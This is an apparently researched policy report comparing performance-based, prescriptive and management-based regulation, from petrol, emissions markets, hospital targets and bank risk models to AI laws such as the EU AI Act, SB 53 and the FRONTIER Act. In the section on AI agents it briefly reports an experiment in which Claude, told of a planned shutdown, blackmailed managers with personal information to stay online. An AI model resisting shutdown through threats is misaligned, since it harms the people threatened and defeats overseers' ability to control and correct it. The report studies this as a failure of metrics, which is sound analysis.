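Some volatile organic compounds (VOCs) are almost 80 times as reactive as others. Butane evaporates very easily but does comparatively little to form ozone. The National Research Council's *Ozone-Forming Potential of Reformulated Gasoline* (1999) explains that American refiners added large amounts of butane to petrol as an inexpensive substitute when the government phased out lead, which had stopped engines from knocking. Refiners could meet the federal limit simply by removing this butane. Olefins and aromatic hydrocarbons form far more ozone, but they cost more to remove, and the federal rule gave refiners no extra credit for removing them.

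The refiners really did reduce VOC emissions, but they mostly cut the wrong VOCs. The makers of diesel engines had instead exploited a difference between test conditions and driving on the road.

Local air chemistry may also explain part of the federal result. Ozone forms from both nitrogen oxides and VOCs, so removing some VOCs makes little difference where nitrogen oxides are the scarcer ingredient. Aldy (2017), in *Evaluating a Discretionary Safety Valve*, notes that ozone in many urban areas depends mainly on nitrogen oxides. California's rule seems to have done little to reduce ozone outside the south of the state, so its petrol might not have reduced ozone much in other American cities either.

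Aldy tested the federal rules differently, by studying what happened when EPA suspended them after hurricanes had cut fuel supplies. In states far from the storms, ozone barely changed, but fine particles rose by about 20 per cent in the two months after a suspension of the reformulated-petrol rule. The estimate is preliminary and surprisingly large, but if it is right, the federal rule was reducing fine particles, a benefit that studies of ozone could not detect.

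### Was flexibility the problem, or the proxy?

Auffhammer and Kellogg conclude that flexibility lowered the environmental benefit. But the federal rule also used a poor proxy, counting a gram of butane the same as a gram of a much more reactive compound. A regulator could have corrected the proxy and still left the choice of compounds to the refiner.

Suppose that removing a gram of butane costs 1 cent and prevents one unit of ozone, while removing a gram of olefins costs 4 cents and prevents ten units. Under a rule that requires refiners to remove 10 grams of VOCs, they will remove 10 grams of butane, which costs 10 cents and prevents ten units of ozone. A reactivity-weighted limit would instead multiply each gram removed by the ozone it prevents, and require

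*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ ≥ 10,

where *x* is the number of grams of each compound removed and *w* is its weight, 1 for butane and 10 for olefins. The refiner now looks for the lowest cost per unit of ozone, which is 1 cent for butane and 0.4 cents for olefins. It removes a single gram of olefins, for 4 cents. For the original 10 cents, it could prevent 25 units.

California's rule was also less rigid than it sounds. It set limits for eight properties of petrol, but refiners could sell a different blend if they certified it, for example with a model that predicted its emissions. The limits also didn't dictate what equipment refineries used. In some ways it was a performance-based rule with a better proxy.

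The choice of proxy therefore seems to have been the main mistake, and flexibility made it worse. If the federal rule had required refiners to cut every VOC by the same percentage, they would have had to remove some olefins too. But a weighted limit would also have had problems. The right weights depend on the local air, so a single national set would overstate the reduction in ozone wherever nitrogen oxides are scarce. None of these studies tested such a limit, so the case for it rests on chemistry and arithmetic.

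### A later estimate of the same rules

In a preliminary paper, *Localizing Environmental Regulation* (2023), the economist Joseph Aldy and Auffhammer assembled new data and extended the analysis to 2020.

| | Federal reformulated petrol | California petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1992–2003, range across models | 3–5% lower | 8–15% lower |
| Ozone, 1992–2003, preferred model | 5% lower | 10% lower |
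| Ozone, 2004–2020, preferred model | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| Increase in price per gallon, 2000–2012 | 6–9 cents | About 25 cents |

In the earlier period, California's petrol still reduced ozone more, but the federal petrol now had an effect as well. After 2003 the results for California depend on the model. Six of the seven versions show reductions of 13 to 31 per cent, but the version that allows most fully for underlying trends shows none. Aldy and Auffhammer nevertheless conclude that California's petrol continues to deliver large improvements, which is more than their preferred model supports. California was also tightening its limits on exhaust emissions in those years, and the effects of the petrol and the tighter limits are hard to separate.

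The new figures also make California's rule look less cost-effective. Dividing price by effect in the preferred model for 1992–2003 gives a cost of 1.2 to 1.8 cents per percentage point of ozone reduction for federal petrol and 2.5 cents for California's. The comparison is rough, because the prices come mostly from a later period and Californian petrol may be expensive for other reasons, such as weak competition. With the earlier estimate of 8 to 11 cents a gallon, California's petrol cost about 1 cent a point. A percentage point is also worth more in Los Angeles, where ozone levels are higher and many people breathe the air. The evidence that California's rule cut ozone further is fairly good, at least before 2004, but the evidence that it was better value is much weaker.

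Cleaner cars may explain why the federal effect disappeared. A 22 per cent reduction from better petrol cut nitrogen oxides by 132 milligrams a mile in a car from 2000 that emitted 600, but by only 15 in a car from 2010 that emitted 70. Anyone who evaluated the federal rule using only the later data would have judged it useless, even though it had probably worked earlier.

### Continuous monitoring in Surat

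An experiment in India shows how much better a limit can work when the regulator measures emissions directly and acts on the measurement. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that the researchers conducted with the state of Gujarat's pollution regulator in Surat, an industrial city of 7 million people. The trial covered 318 large coal-burning plants, most of them in the textile industry.

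The regulator left 156 plants under the existing rules, which required them to install pollution-control equipment and keep the concentration of particles in their smoke below a fixed limit. Inspectors checked the smoke only occasionally. Every plant had installed some equipment, so an official who checked only for that would have found nothing wrong, but about 30 per cent of the plants were over the limit when the study began.

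The other 162 plants joined a market. An instrument in each chimney measured particles continuously, and the regulator capped the total weight of particles the group could emit. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram. The regulator gave away 80 per cent of the permits and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade them. If a plant emitted more than its permits covered, the regulator took a fine of 200 rupees for each extra kilogram from a deposit the plant had already paid.

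Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others. They held enough permits in 99 per cent of cases, whereas 66 per cent of plants had met the old limit before the trial. Greenstone and colleagues estimated from more than 8,000 bids to buy and sell permits that the market reduced the running cost of controlling a given amount of pollution by 11 per cent. They also estimated that the value of the lives saved by expanding the market would be at least 25 times the costs.

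The instruments alone do not explain this result, because plants in both groups had them and an earlier randomised trial had found that installing them did not change emissions. Under the existing rules, officials could punish a plant only on the basis of samples they had taken in person, whereas in the market the instrument readings determined the fine. Engineers had estimated that removing a kilogram of particles cost between 10 and 40 rupees, so a fine of 200 rupees would deter evasion even if the regulator caught only slightly more than one evader in five. A plant could not avoid fines by switching off its instrument, because the regulator filled gaps in the data with high assumed emissions and raised the assumed figure as the gaps grew.

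The trial changed many things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from measurement and how much from trading or automatic fines. The cap also turned out to be stricter than the old rules, and the regulator lowered it from 280 tons a month to 170 during the trial, so some of the reduction came from the stricter limit. The old rules already included a performance-based limit on concentration, but it was poorly enforced. The trial therefore compared a well-enforced performance-based rule with a combination of a prescriptive rule and a poorly enforced performance-based one.

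Even this measure has a weakness like that of the American petrol rule. The instruments measure the total weight of particles, but the finest particles are the most dangerous. A cyclone, a cheap device that spins dust out of the smoke, removes 60 to 90 per cent of all particles but at most 40 per cent of the fine ones. The problem is limited because nearly all the plants already had a cyclone, but the effect on health is still less certain than the effect on the total weight of particles emitted.

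Chile had tried a similar market earlier with a much worse proxy. Its regulators could not measure particles well enough, so they regulated the capacity of each plant's boilers instead. A plant that fitted a filter or switched to a cleaner fuel got no credit, and the market eventually ended.

### Emissions markets elsewhere

Most evidence on emissions markets does not come from randomised trials. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2012) matched plants in Southern California's market for nitrogen oxides with similar Californian plants outside it, and found that emissions fell by 20 per cent relative to the comparison plants. That is close to the result in Surat, but its reliability depends on how well the plants were matched, and researchers have long disagreed about what the plants would have emitted under the old rules.

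A fall in total emissions also doesn't show where plants cut them. In Resources, Auffhammer and Kellogg cite research by Meredith Fowlie on a major American market in which plants cut emissions mainly where pollution did little harm, rather than in dense cities. This was less of a risk in Surat, because the plants were on average 11 kilometres apart and particles from a tall chimney travel much further.

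Gujarat has since begun a second market in Ahmedabad, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide. Their results should help show whether the improvement in Surat depended on a research team that had spent a decade working with the regulator.

### England's four-hour target

In 2004 England began requiring its public hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95 per cent in 2010. The target measured only time, so a hospital got the same credit for a hasty diagnosis as for a careful one. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had waited too long, but earned only about $140 for treating an average patient. Managers who kept missing the target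 were likely to lose their jobs.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the target cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes and their mortality by 14 per cent. These gains came even though the target looks easy to game and doctors did change their decisions to meet the deadline.

The target applied to every hospital at once, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits beforehand, so the economists had no untreated group for comparison. They instead used a method called bunching. Waiting times show a very large spike at four hours, but without a target the curve should be smooth. The economists estimated that smooth curve and used the difference to calculate how many patients the hospitals had hurried through. They then compared patients' outcomes with those the smooth curve predicted. This works only if hospitals did not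 choose to hurry the patients who were likely to survive anyway. The hurried patients resembled the others in the characteristics the economists could check, but doctors can see things that the data do not record.

To meet the deadline, doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people. In a 2018 working paper, Gruber and colleagues estimate that this raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. The extra patients used few resources on the wards, which suggests that doctors admitted many of them only to meet the deadline.

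The target could have saved lives through extra admissions or shorter waits, so the economists looked for patients for whom it had changed only one of the two. The target's effect on waits varied with the severity of patients' conditions, while its effect on admissions varied little, and its effect on mortality varied strongly. When the wards were less crowded, the target led to more extra admissions but shortened waits only slightly more, and mortality was no lower. Shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, therefore seem to have saved lives.

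The 14 per cent reduction was in deaths within 30 days. After a year the reduction was 3 per cent, mainly because many more patients had died by then, so a similar number of lives saved was a smaller share of deaths. The estimate covers only patients whose wait the target changed. It leaves out any gains or losses from hospitals reorganising to meet the target. The fine was the same for a five-hour wait as for a twelve-hour one, so it gave hospitals no reason to hurry once a patient had waited four hours.

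### Similar targets in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand introduced a looser six-hour target in 2009, without England's financial incentives. Researchers studied 18 of the country's 20 health districts from 2006 to 2012. According to the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *Fewer deaths in EDs when length of stay reduced*, deaths in emergency departments fell by half, or about 700 fewer than if the earlier trend had continued. Deaths on the wards did not rise, which suggests that the drop did not come from moving dying patients there.

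Staff at many hospitals gamed this target too, by moving patients into short-stay units so that they would not count as breaches. Readmissions within 30 days rose by about 1 per cent. The hospitals spent about NZ$52 million on meeting the target, and the researchers could not tell what else that money would have bought. The study estimated the target's effect by comparing results with an extension of the earlier trend, so the estimate includes the effect of anything else that improved emergency care in those years.

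Australian results were more mixed. Open Forum describes a study of almost 4 million visits to 16 hospitals, before and after Western Australia introduced a four-hour rule in 2009 and other states followed in 2012. Overcrowding fell, and staff generally thought care had improved, though some had less time to practise procedures. Deaths within 30 days fell significantly only in Western Australia.

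The Australian findings don't contradict the English ones. The English study isolates patients whose wait the deadline changed, and an effect on them could easily disappear in an average over every patient in a hospital. But the Australian study is a reason to doubt that such a target saves lives everywhere. Where it does, this is probably because one of the easier ways to shorten a recorded wait is to see the patient sooner, which is good for the patient. Removing butane from petrol was also an easy way to comply with a rule, but it did little to protect people's lungs.

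### Banks that estimated their own risk

Hospitals can time how long patients wait, but bank regulators care about losses that have not happened yet. Since 2007, they have let many large banks predict those losses themselves.

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders stand to lose before depositors and other lenders do. Under Basel I, an international agreement from 1988, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a shaky company as for a loan to a sound one. This rewarded banks for choosing the riskier borrower, who paid more interest. Basel II let a bank use its own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and required more capital for loans to riskier borrowers.

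Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new approach. Those banks moved their loans over in stages as supervisors approved each model. Two banks lending to the same company might therefore both estimate its risk of default, with one bank's estimate already determining how much capital that bank had to hold and the other's not yet having any effect.

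For the same company in the same year, the banks' default estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they helped set the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, this reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. Behn and colleagues also calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent, if the requirement had used actual default rates.

The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. The understatement was greater at banks short of capital, and greater still under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. It appeared smaller for the few companies rated by an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the agency's rating.

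The errors in the banks' estimates were larger for loans made after the reform, as Goodhart's law would predict. The banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and Behn and colleagues do not accuse anyone of fraud. Supervisors had little chance of catching the errors by inspecting the models, since many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

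The study does not show that the old rule was better overall. Banks that used models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others, which may have been useful, and nobody weighed that against the thinner protection from losses. The study does show that a regulator's approval of a method is a weak safeguard when the firm benefits from a low reading. A later agreement, Basel III, keeps the models but limits how far they can reduce the capital a bank must hold.

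### A small and uneven body of evidence

| Study | Rules compared | Quality of measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auffhammer and Kellogg | Limit on total VOCs; limits on specific compounds | Total VOCs a poor proxy for ozone | No measurable effect; 16% less ozone in the worst area |
| Aldy and Auffhammer | The same | The same | 5% and 10% less ozone before 2004; no clear effect afterwards |
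| Greenstone and colleagues | Monitored cap with trading; required equipment and spot checks | Continuous, but ignores particle size | 20–30% lower emissions under the cap |
| Fowlie and colleagues | Emissions market; earlier style of regulation | Emissions measured; comparison depends on matching | 20% lower emissions in the market |
| Gruber and colleagues | Four-hour target; estimated outcome without it | Time exact, quality of care ignored | 14% lower 30-day mortality, more tests and admissions |
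| Health Research Council of New Zealand | Six-hour target; earlier trend | Time exact, with some reclassified patients | Half as many deaths in emergency departments |
| Open Forum | Four-hour targets; earlier years | Time exact, quality of care ignored | Less crowding; lower mortality in one state only |
| Behn and colleagues | Banks' own risk estimates; fixed charges | Self-reported prediction | Default risk understated by 22–29% relative to other banks' estimates |

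The table does not support a general preference for either performance-based rules or the alternatives. Only the petrol studies compare a flexible limit with a rule that narrowed the firm's choice, and they cover one product in one country. The hospital studies compare a target with no target, so they cannot show whether a prescriptive rule, such as a minimum number of doctors on each shift, would have saved more or fewer lives than the target did.

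In each of the successes, much of what firms or hospitals did to improve the measured number also improved the result the rule was meant to achieve. This was true even though only Surat had accurate instruments, while England's target was crude and staff in New Zealand partly evaded theirs. By contrast, American refiners could improve their number without doing much for the result by removing butane, and German banks could do the same by lending to companies whose risk their models underestimated. With so few cases, this pattern is only plausible.

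The cases that get studied probably also make performance-based rules look better than they are. Economists can study only recorded outcomes, such as ozone, deaths and defaults, and those are the outcomes for which a regulator can most easily write a workable rule. No comparable study exists of rules against reactor meltdowns, because meltdowns are too rare. Among the cases they can study, however, researchers may prefer rules that failed in unexpected ways, because those make more interesting papers, and that would make the rules look worse.

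## Which AI rules specify results, and how precisely?

Most AI laws require developers to manage their risks or publish information about them, and only a few require them to achieve a stated result. Coglianese's critique applies fully only to those few. Besides performance-based, prescriptive and management-based duties, AI laws contain many disclosure duties, which require a firm to publish or report information but not to make its product safer.

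An enforceable performance standard needs a requirement, a numerical criterion and a test. AI laws usually contain only the requirement and leave somebody else to supply the criterion and the test.

### "An appropriate level of accuracy"

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are either parts of products that EU safety law already covers or systems meant for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

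Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to a performance-based rule. It requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The provider, meaning the firm that puts the system on the market, must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions and name the metric used. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) treats accuracy, robustness and consistency as proxies for what people want, which is a system that does its task as they expect.

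Article 15 does not specify a number or a metric. It calls for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so the legislators evidently knew these were missing.

Some of the Act's other duties are much more exact. For example, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it. This is a prescriptive rule. An inspector can easily check whether two people confirmed the match, but both may be wrong.

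### What a credit-scoring company would have to show

Suppose a company sells banks a model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. The Act counts this as a high-risk use. The company tests the model on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted. A bank loses €5,000 on each default and €400 in profit on each good borrower it refuses.

| Applicants the bank refuses | Defaulters refused | Good borrowers refused | Accuracy | Cost to the bank |
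|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | €2.5 million |
| Riskiest 500 | 200 | 300 | 94% | €1.62 million |
| Riskiest 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 91% | €1.28 million |

Refusing 1,000 applicants costs the bank the least of these three policies but is the least accurate. Lending to everybody is 95 per cent accurate and doesn't require a model.

The company would therefore probably declare a different metric, such as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. If this model scores 0.78, the company can print that figure in its instructions and describe the test behind it, but Article 15 sets no minimum for an inspector to compare it with.

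The score also depends on whom the company includes in the test. Adding applicants with very poor credit records would raise the AUC because they are easy to rank, but the model would be no better at judging borderline cases. Unless a standard specified which applicants to include, this form of teaching to the test could be lawful.

Robustness is just as open to interpretation. If a recession raised the default rate from 5 to 8 per cent, the model might still rank borrowers as well as before while underestimating their average risk by more than a third. It would look robust by its AUC but not by its predicted default rate. If the AUC fell to 0.74 after two years, somebody would also have to decide whether the model was still performing consistently. For credit scoring, the provider makes these judgements itself before the sale, because the Act does not require an outside body to approve the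 system. Authorities can investigate later.

Yet credit scoring is one of the easier cases, because borrowers either repay or default and the bank finds out within a few years. The main gap in the evidence is that the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Acceptable risk under Article 9

Article 9 of the EU AI Act is a management-based rule. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up, document and maintain a process for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must reduce these risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", and must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses these metrics and thresholds. Article 9 does not fix an acceptable level of risk or a way to measure it, so it is not a performance standard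 even though it requires testing.

In the credit example, a bank that refuses 1,000 applicants turns away about 7 per cent of the good borrowers, while one that refuses 500 turns away about 3 per cent. One provider might accept 7 per cent, and a competitor might accept no more than 3 per cent. Both could keep faultless risk files, and an inspector who thought 7 per cent was too high would have no threshold to cite.

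This is an example of what Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call a technical deficit, in which legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. Jack Clark works for Anthropic, an AI company that such laws regulate, but the gap is plain from the Act itself. Hadfield and Clark distinguish outcomes that a government states as a metric, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, from outcomes stated as a principle, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents. "Acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy are principles. They let one law cover both exam marking and credit scoring, which no single number could do. But somebody still has to decide what is acceptable in each case, and that depends on values as much as on engineering.

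Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. A risk that appears only when a customer connects the system to other software may fall outside the article.

### Late standards and a later start

Harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies, are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, which concerns a firm's procedures rather than its product's performance. In 2026 Gardhouse and colleagues still found no definition of consistency in the Act or prevailing technical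 standards.

The delay to the standards was a main reason for postponing the law's high-risk duties. On 29 June 2026, the EU's member states gave final approval to amendments that moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 9 or Article 15 yet.

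Even the finished standards may contain few numbers. CEN and CENELEC are writing general standards for very different high-risk systems, so a standard may specify how to choose a metric, draw a sample and record the result without setting the required level. An inspector could still use such a standard to at least reject a test with a badly chosen sample.

### Why Article 15 suits agents less well

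An AI agent carries out a long series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 15's proxies work for systems with a fixed task and known right answers, such as image recognition or credit scoring, but not for agents. An agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single decision is clearly correct and accuracy has little meaning. Measuring consistency usually means measuring how much accuracy or robustness varies over time, so it has the same problems.

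They consider robustness the most useful of the three, because it concerns how behaviour holds up when conditions change. But the Act deals mainly with technical faults, for which it suggests backups and fail-safe plans. A backup server would not help if an agent had no technical fault but pursued its goal in a way nobody wanted.

Their main example is an office vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run in 2025. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks people asked for, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who pressed for them, and the business lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

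This example supports only part of the argument. Profit was an excellent measure of the vending machine's success, and it showed the failure at once. The problem was that good results in one office did not predict results in another. The same problem arises with any product that behaves differently in tests than in use.

Another Anthropic experiment fits the argument better. Claude had a broad goal in a simulated company and learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A metric that recorded only whether Claude stayed online to pursue its goal would have counted the blackmail as a success, which Coglianese would call tunnel vision.

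Article 15 may not apply to an agent, because high-risk status depends partly on the agent's intended use. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

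### Limits that developers set for themselves

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable ones must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. This duty has applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet it, and a provider that follows the code is presumed to comply.

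The code is mainly management-based. A provider must examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The provider must also define risk tiers linked to what a model can do, allow a safety margin, and hold back or restrict the model if the risk is unacceptable.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it helps novices complete 40 per cent of a test of hazardous laboratory work. The developer allows a safety margin of 10 percentage points, so a model that reaches 32 per cent triggers the safeguards. This is a performance limit with a requirement, a criterion and a test. But the developer chose the limit, and a competitor could choose 60 per cent. The EU's AI Office may challenge either figure, but the AI Act does not specify one.

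Gardhouse and colleagues consider the code comparatively comprehensive because it requires testing with tools and over long tasks, and gives outside evaluators a role. They are less confident in its safeguards against an agent that gradually adopts harmful strategies, since most safeguards work best against a single bad request or action.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also relies on developers' own limits. A developer of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's definition of catastrophic risk, as published by Counsel Stack, covers a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Those figures determine which risks the framework must address, but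 don't limit how likely such a disaster may be.

The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents and publish information about new models, so it combines management-based and disclosure duties. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. If one developer promises never to release a model above a stated score and another promises only a careful review, both may release equally dangerous models, but only the first has clearly broken a promise. Public pressure and competition for customers may still push developers to promise more.

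New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to a performance-based rule. The version legislators passed in 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would have struggled to decide which risks were unreasonable, but the ban applied to the model itself. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended law dropped the ban and followed California's approach. It is mostly about the developer's paperwork and conduct. The New York State Senate's text defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks. The law takes effect in January 2027.

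### Medical devices

American medical-device law is the most developed example of performance-based regulation of AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that diagnoses or treats patients, using broad legal tests. A new type of device may need a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", while most AI devices must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. But the FDA applies these tests to a product with a stated use, so it can ask for figures on how well the product performs.

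In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist to interpret them. Before its trial, the company set targets for the system to detect at least 85 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly clear at least 82.5 per cent of those without it. The system achieved about 87 and 90 per cent.

AI companies often want to retrain a model after approval, and the old test results may not hold for the new version. Since 2022, Congress has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the company lists the changes it expects to make, describes how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It may release a new version without another application if the change stays within the plan and the new version passes the agreed tests.

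The exact wording of those tests can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a plan requires the lower end of a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the system's detection rate to be above 85 per cent. A retrained version that detects 87 per cent of cases among 500 patients with the disease would fail, because the interval runs from about 84 to 90 per cent. If it achieved the same rate among 2,000 patients, it would pass, because the lower end would be about 85.5 per cent.

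This regime combines a performance-based rule with management-based and prescriptive elements, since the approved plan also specifies the retraining procedure. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model because the developer cannot list every change that matters.

### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires developers of the most advanced models to achieve a stated level of safety, but one bill would define such a level. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others, calls for enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Licensed private verifiers would judge whether the largest developers meet this standard.

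The bill requires a weighing of probability and magnitude but gives no formula. The simplest reading would approve a model if

*B* > *p* × *H*,

where *B* is the annual benefit, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe each year and *H* is the harm it would do. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $100 billion a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause would kill a million people. If officials value each life at $10 million, the harm is $10 trillion, and the model passes as long as *p* is below 1 per cent. On this reading, a model with a one-in-200 chance each year of killing a million people would be acceptable. If its benefits doubled, so would the permitted risk.

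A regulator could read the bill more strictly, but would still have to estimate *p*. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show directly that the annual probability was below 1 per cent. Verifiers would therefore have to rely on proxies. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and metrics in its licence application, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would decide whether they were adequate.

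Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill partly because it stays flexible by keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wants minimum federal standards that define when a developer's framework is adequate. The bill partly does this, since frameworks would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). However, the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

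LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless it becomes law first.

Senators have discussed a more general duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by late September.

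In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework that may lead to a more conventional performance-based rule. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls for "measurable, risk-based standards" from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers would not be allowed to release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. But the framework includes no bill text and sets no required level of safety, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell's framework also leaves enforcement undecided. The Democrats won the Senate in November, so Cantwell may soon chair the committee and have a better chance of making the framework law.

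### How much of this the critique reaches

| Rule | Central duty | Main type | Position in December 2026 | Reach of the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Performance-based, with some disclosure | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Through later standards |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Manage risks until they are "acceptable" | Management-based | Same dates | Hardly |
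| AI Act, face-recognition check | Two people confirm a match | Prescriptive | Same dates | Hardly |
| AI Act, Article 55 and code of practice | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Management-based | In force; code voluntary | Only developers' own limits |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a risk framework | Management-based and disclosure | In force | Only developers' own limits |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Management-based and disclosure | Applies from January 2027 | Only developers' own limits |
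| US medical-device rules | Show safety and effectiveness, or equivalence | Performance-based, with approved procedures for changes | In force | Directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Performance-based and management-based | Pending | Directly, if it passes |
| Senate draft | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | General duty | Talks stalled in September | Depends on the final text |
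| Cantwell's framework | Meet measurable federal standards | Probably performance-based | No bill text | Through later standards |

The critique also applies directly to laws on self-driving vehicles, since they require the vehicles to drive as safely as a competent human.

Some of the rules to which the critique directly applies should worry a regulator much more than others. A system that reads eye photographs might do worse with a camera not used in its trial, and one that looks only for diabetic disease could miss glaucoma. But it has one stated use, doctors can check its answers, and a known company is responsible for it. The critique is much stronger for the FRONTIER Act, which would apply a similar approach to models with countless uses and to disasters that nobody can count in advance.

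How strongly the critique applies to Article 15 and Cantwell's framework will depend on what the standards contain. Firms may start to optimise for required scores if the standards set them, but if the standards don't, inspectors will still struggle to show that any system falls short.

Management-based and disclosure rules largely avoid the problem of specifying a result, except when a developer writes a numerical limit into its own framework. The developer can game that limit like any other, and can also choose an easy one or change it later. California allows such a change as long as the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Under either kind of rule, a developer can also follow a plan faithfully and still release a dangerous model.

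## What happened when rules put a number on bias in software?

Most AI laws leave the required result vague, but two American measures put numbers on bias in software. A New York City law made employers measure how their hiring tools treat different groups, without requiring a particular result. In a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to numerical limits on how far the audience for a housing advertisement could differ from the people eligible to see it.

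### The impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applications. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and told candidates about the tool. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise after that.

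The main number in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the impact ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

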